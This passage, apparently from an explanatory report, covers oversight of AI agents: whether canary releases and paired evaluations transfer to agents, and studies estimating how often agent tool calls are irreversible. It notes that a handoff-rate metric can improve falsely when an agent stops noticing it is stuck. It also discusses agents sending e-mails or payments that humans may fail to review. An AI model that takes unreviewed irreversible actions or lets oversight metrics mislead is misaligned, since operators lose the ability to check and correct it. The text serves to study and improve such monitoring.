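A company can reduce these drawbacks by holding only unusual actions. The refund shop might pay regular customers at once and hold refunds to new accounts. This works if most errors occur in refunds to new accounts, which the shop can learn only by also checking some refunds to regular customers.

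### Whether release methods transfer to agents

Many engineers regard an agent as another kind of software that needs a few new measurements. AWS's advice on canaries for agents follows ordinary release practice. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that Datadog now lets teams compare versions of an agent on real traffic instead of relying only on prepared test cases. A panel in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) recommends evaluating models continuously because gradual drift can lead to significant errors.

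There are good reasons for this view. A support agent answers thousands of similar questions, a company can send some to each version, and customers who get a useless answer usually write again. The refund agent is also close to ordinary software in this respect, except for the 20 days.

The opposing argument is that agents with open-ended tasks lack the comparable units, control group and quick signal that a canary release needs.

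Google counts requests, which are much alike, but an agent's task might be anything from correcting a spelling mistake to doing a week of research. Tasks are also hard to count. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link the requests that customers' agents send to its models into whole sessions, so its study examined each tool call in isolation. A company knows more about its own agent, but it still has to decide whether a task that the user abandoned halfway was a failure.

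A fair control group is hard to find when tasks are few and differ greatly. If a company has 40 suppliers, a 5% canary assigns two of them to the new version of its negotiating agent. If one of those two goes bankrupt that month, the new version will look much worse than the old one.

Lonkar's method of giving both versions the same cases solves part of this. In the Claude Code example, a team needed about 3,000 tasks in each group to detect a drop in completed tasks from 80% to 77%. Suppose instead that both versions attempt every task, with only the old version succeeding on 6% of tasks and only the new version succeeding on 3%. The results match on the other 91%, so those tasks don't help show which version is better. The team then needs only about 780 tasks. But both versions can attempt the same task only if each works on its own copy, which isn't possible for tasks such as negotiating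 with a supplier.

Teams often lack a quick signal because checking the work takes as long as doing it. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test, and that in law, medicine or finance a reviewer may need as much expertise as the author. Teams are then tempted to measure something easier, such as how often the agent hands a task to a human. That number can fall because the agent has improved, but also because it has become worse at noticing that it is stuck. Reid and colleagues make this problem central to their guidance on groups of agents. A measurement should capture what it claims to and agree with what happens in real use. No single test of an agent reliably does both, so they recommend combining several kinds.

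Both sides seem right about different agents. The release methods transfer almost unchanged to agents whose tasks are short, frequent and have a checkable result. When tasks are long and varied, a canary still limits the damage, because an agent that deals with only two suppliers can offend only those two. But it provides little evidence about whether to give the agent the other 38.

### How often agents do something irreversible

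In the largest study of how often agents take irreversible actions, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API between late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, made 80% of the calls, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way.

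Claude made these judgements from the context of each call. Anthropic compared them with internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its staff couldn't read the conversations. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Claude also couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, or detect whether the customer's staff reviewed the result afterwards.

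The 0.8% is a share of calls, and a task can contain many. If irreversible calls were spread at random, a task with 50 calls would have about a 33% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33), but they probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files dozens of times before it does anything final, which lowers the overall share. Several reversible calls can also have an irreversible effect together, which a study of single calls can't detect.

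The irreversible share is much higher when counting tools instead of calls. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They classed 62% as having no effect and 21.5% as irreversible. The two figures are compatible because an agent may have a tool for deleting an account and never use it.

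The labels are uncertain. Sufi, who co-authored the classification, reviewed 148 labels with the help of an AI system and agreed with only 75. In 67 of the other cases, he considered the tool harder to reverse than its label indicated. Much of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see the change and who could undo it. Claude's judgements of a million calls are unlikely to be exact either, and the true share could well be a few times higher or lower than 0.8%.

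The mix of tasks that agents do is likely to change. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available MCP tools and estimated their use from download numbers. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast. A download doesn't prove that an agent ever called the tool, so the trend is better evidence of what people want agents to do than of what agents have done.

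Stein attributes the rise mainly to general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These are the hardest to sort by reversibility. An agent can use the same mouse click to open a menu, publish a post or send an instant payment, so a company that wants to hold the payment has to recognise what the agent is clicking on.
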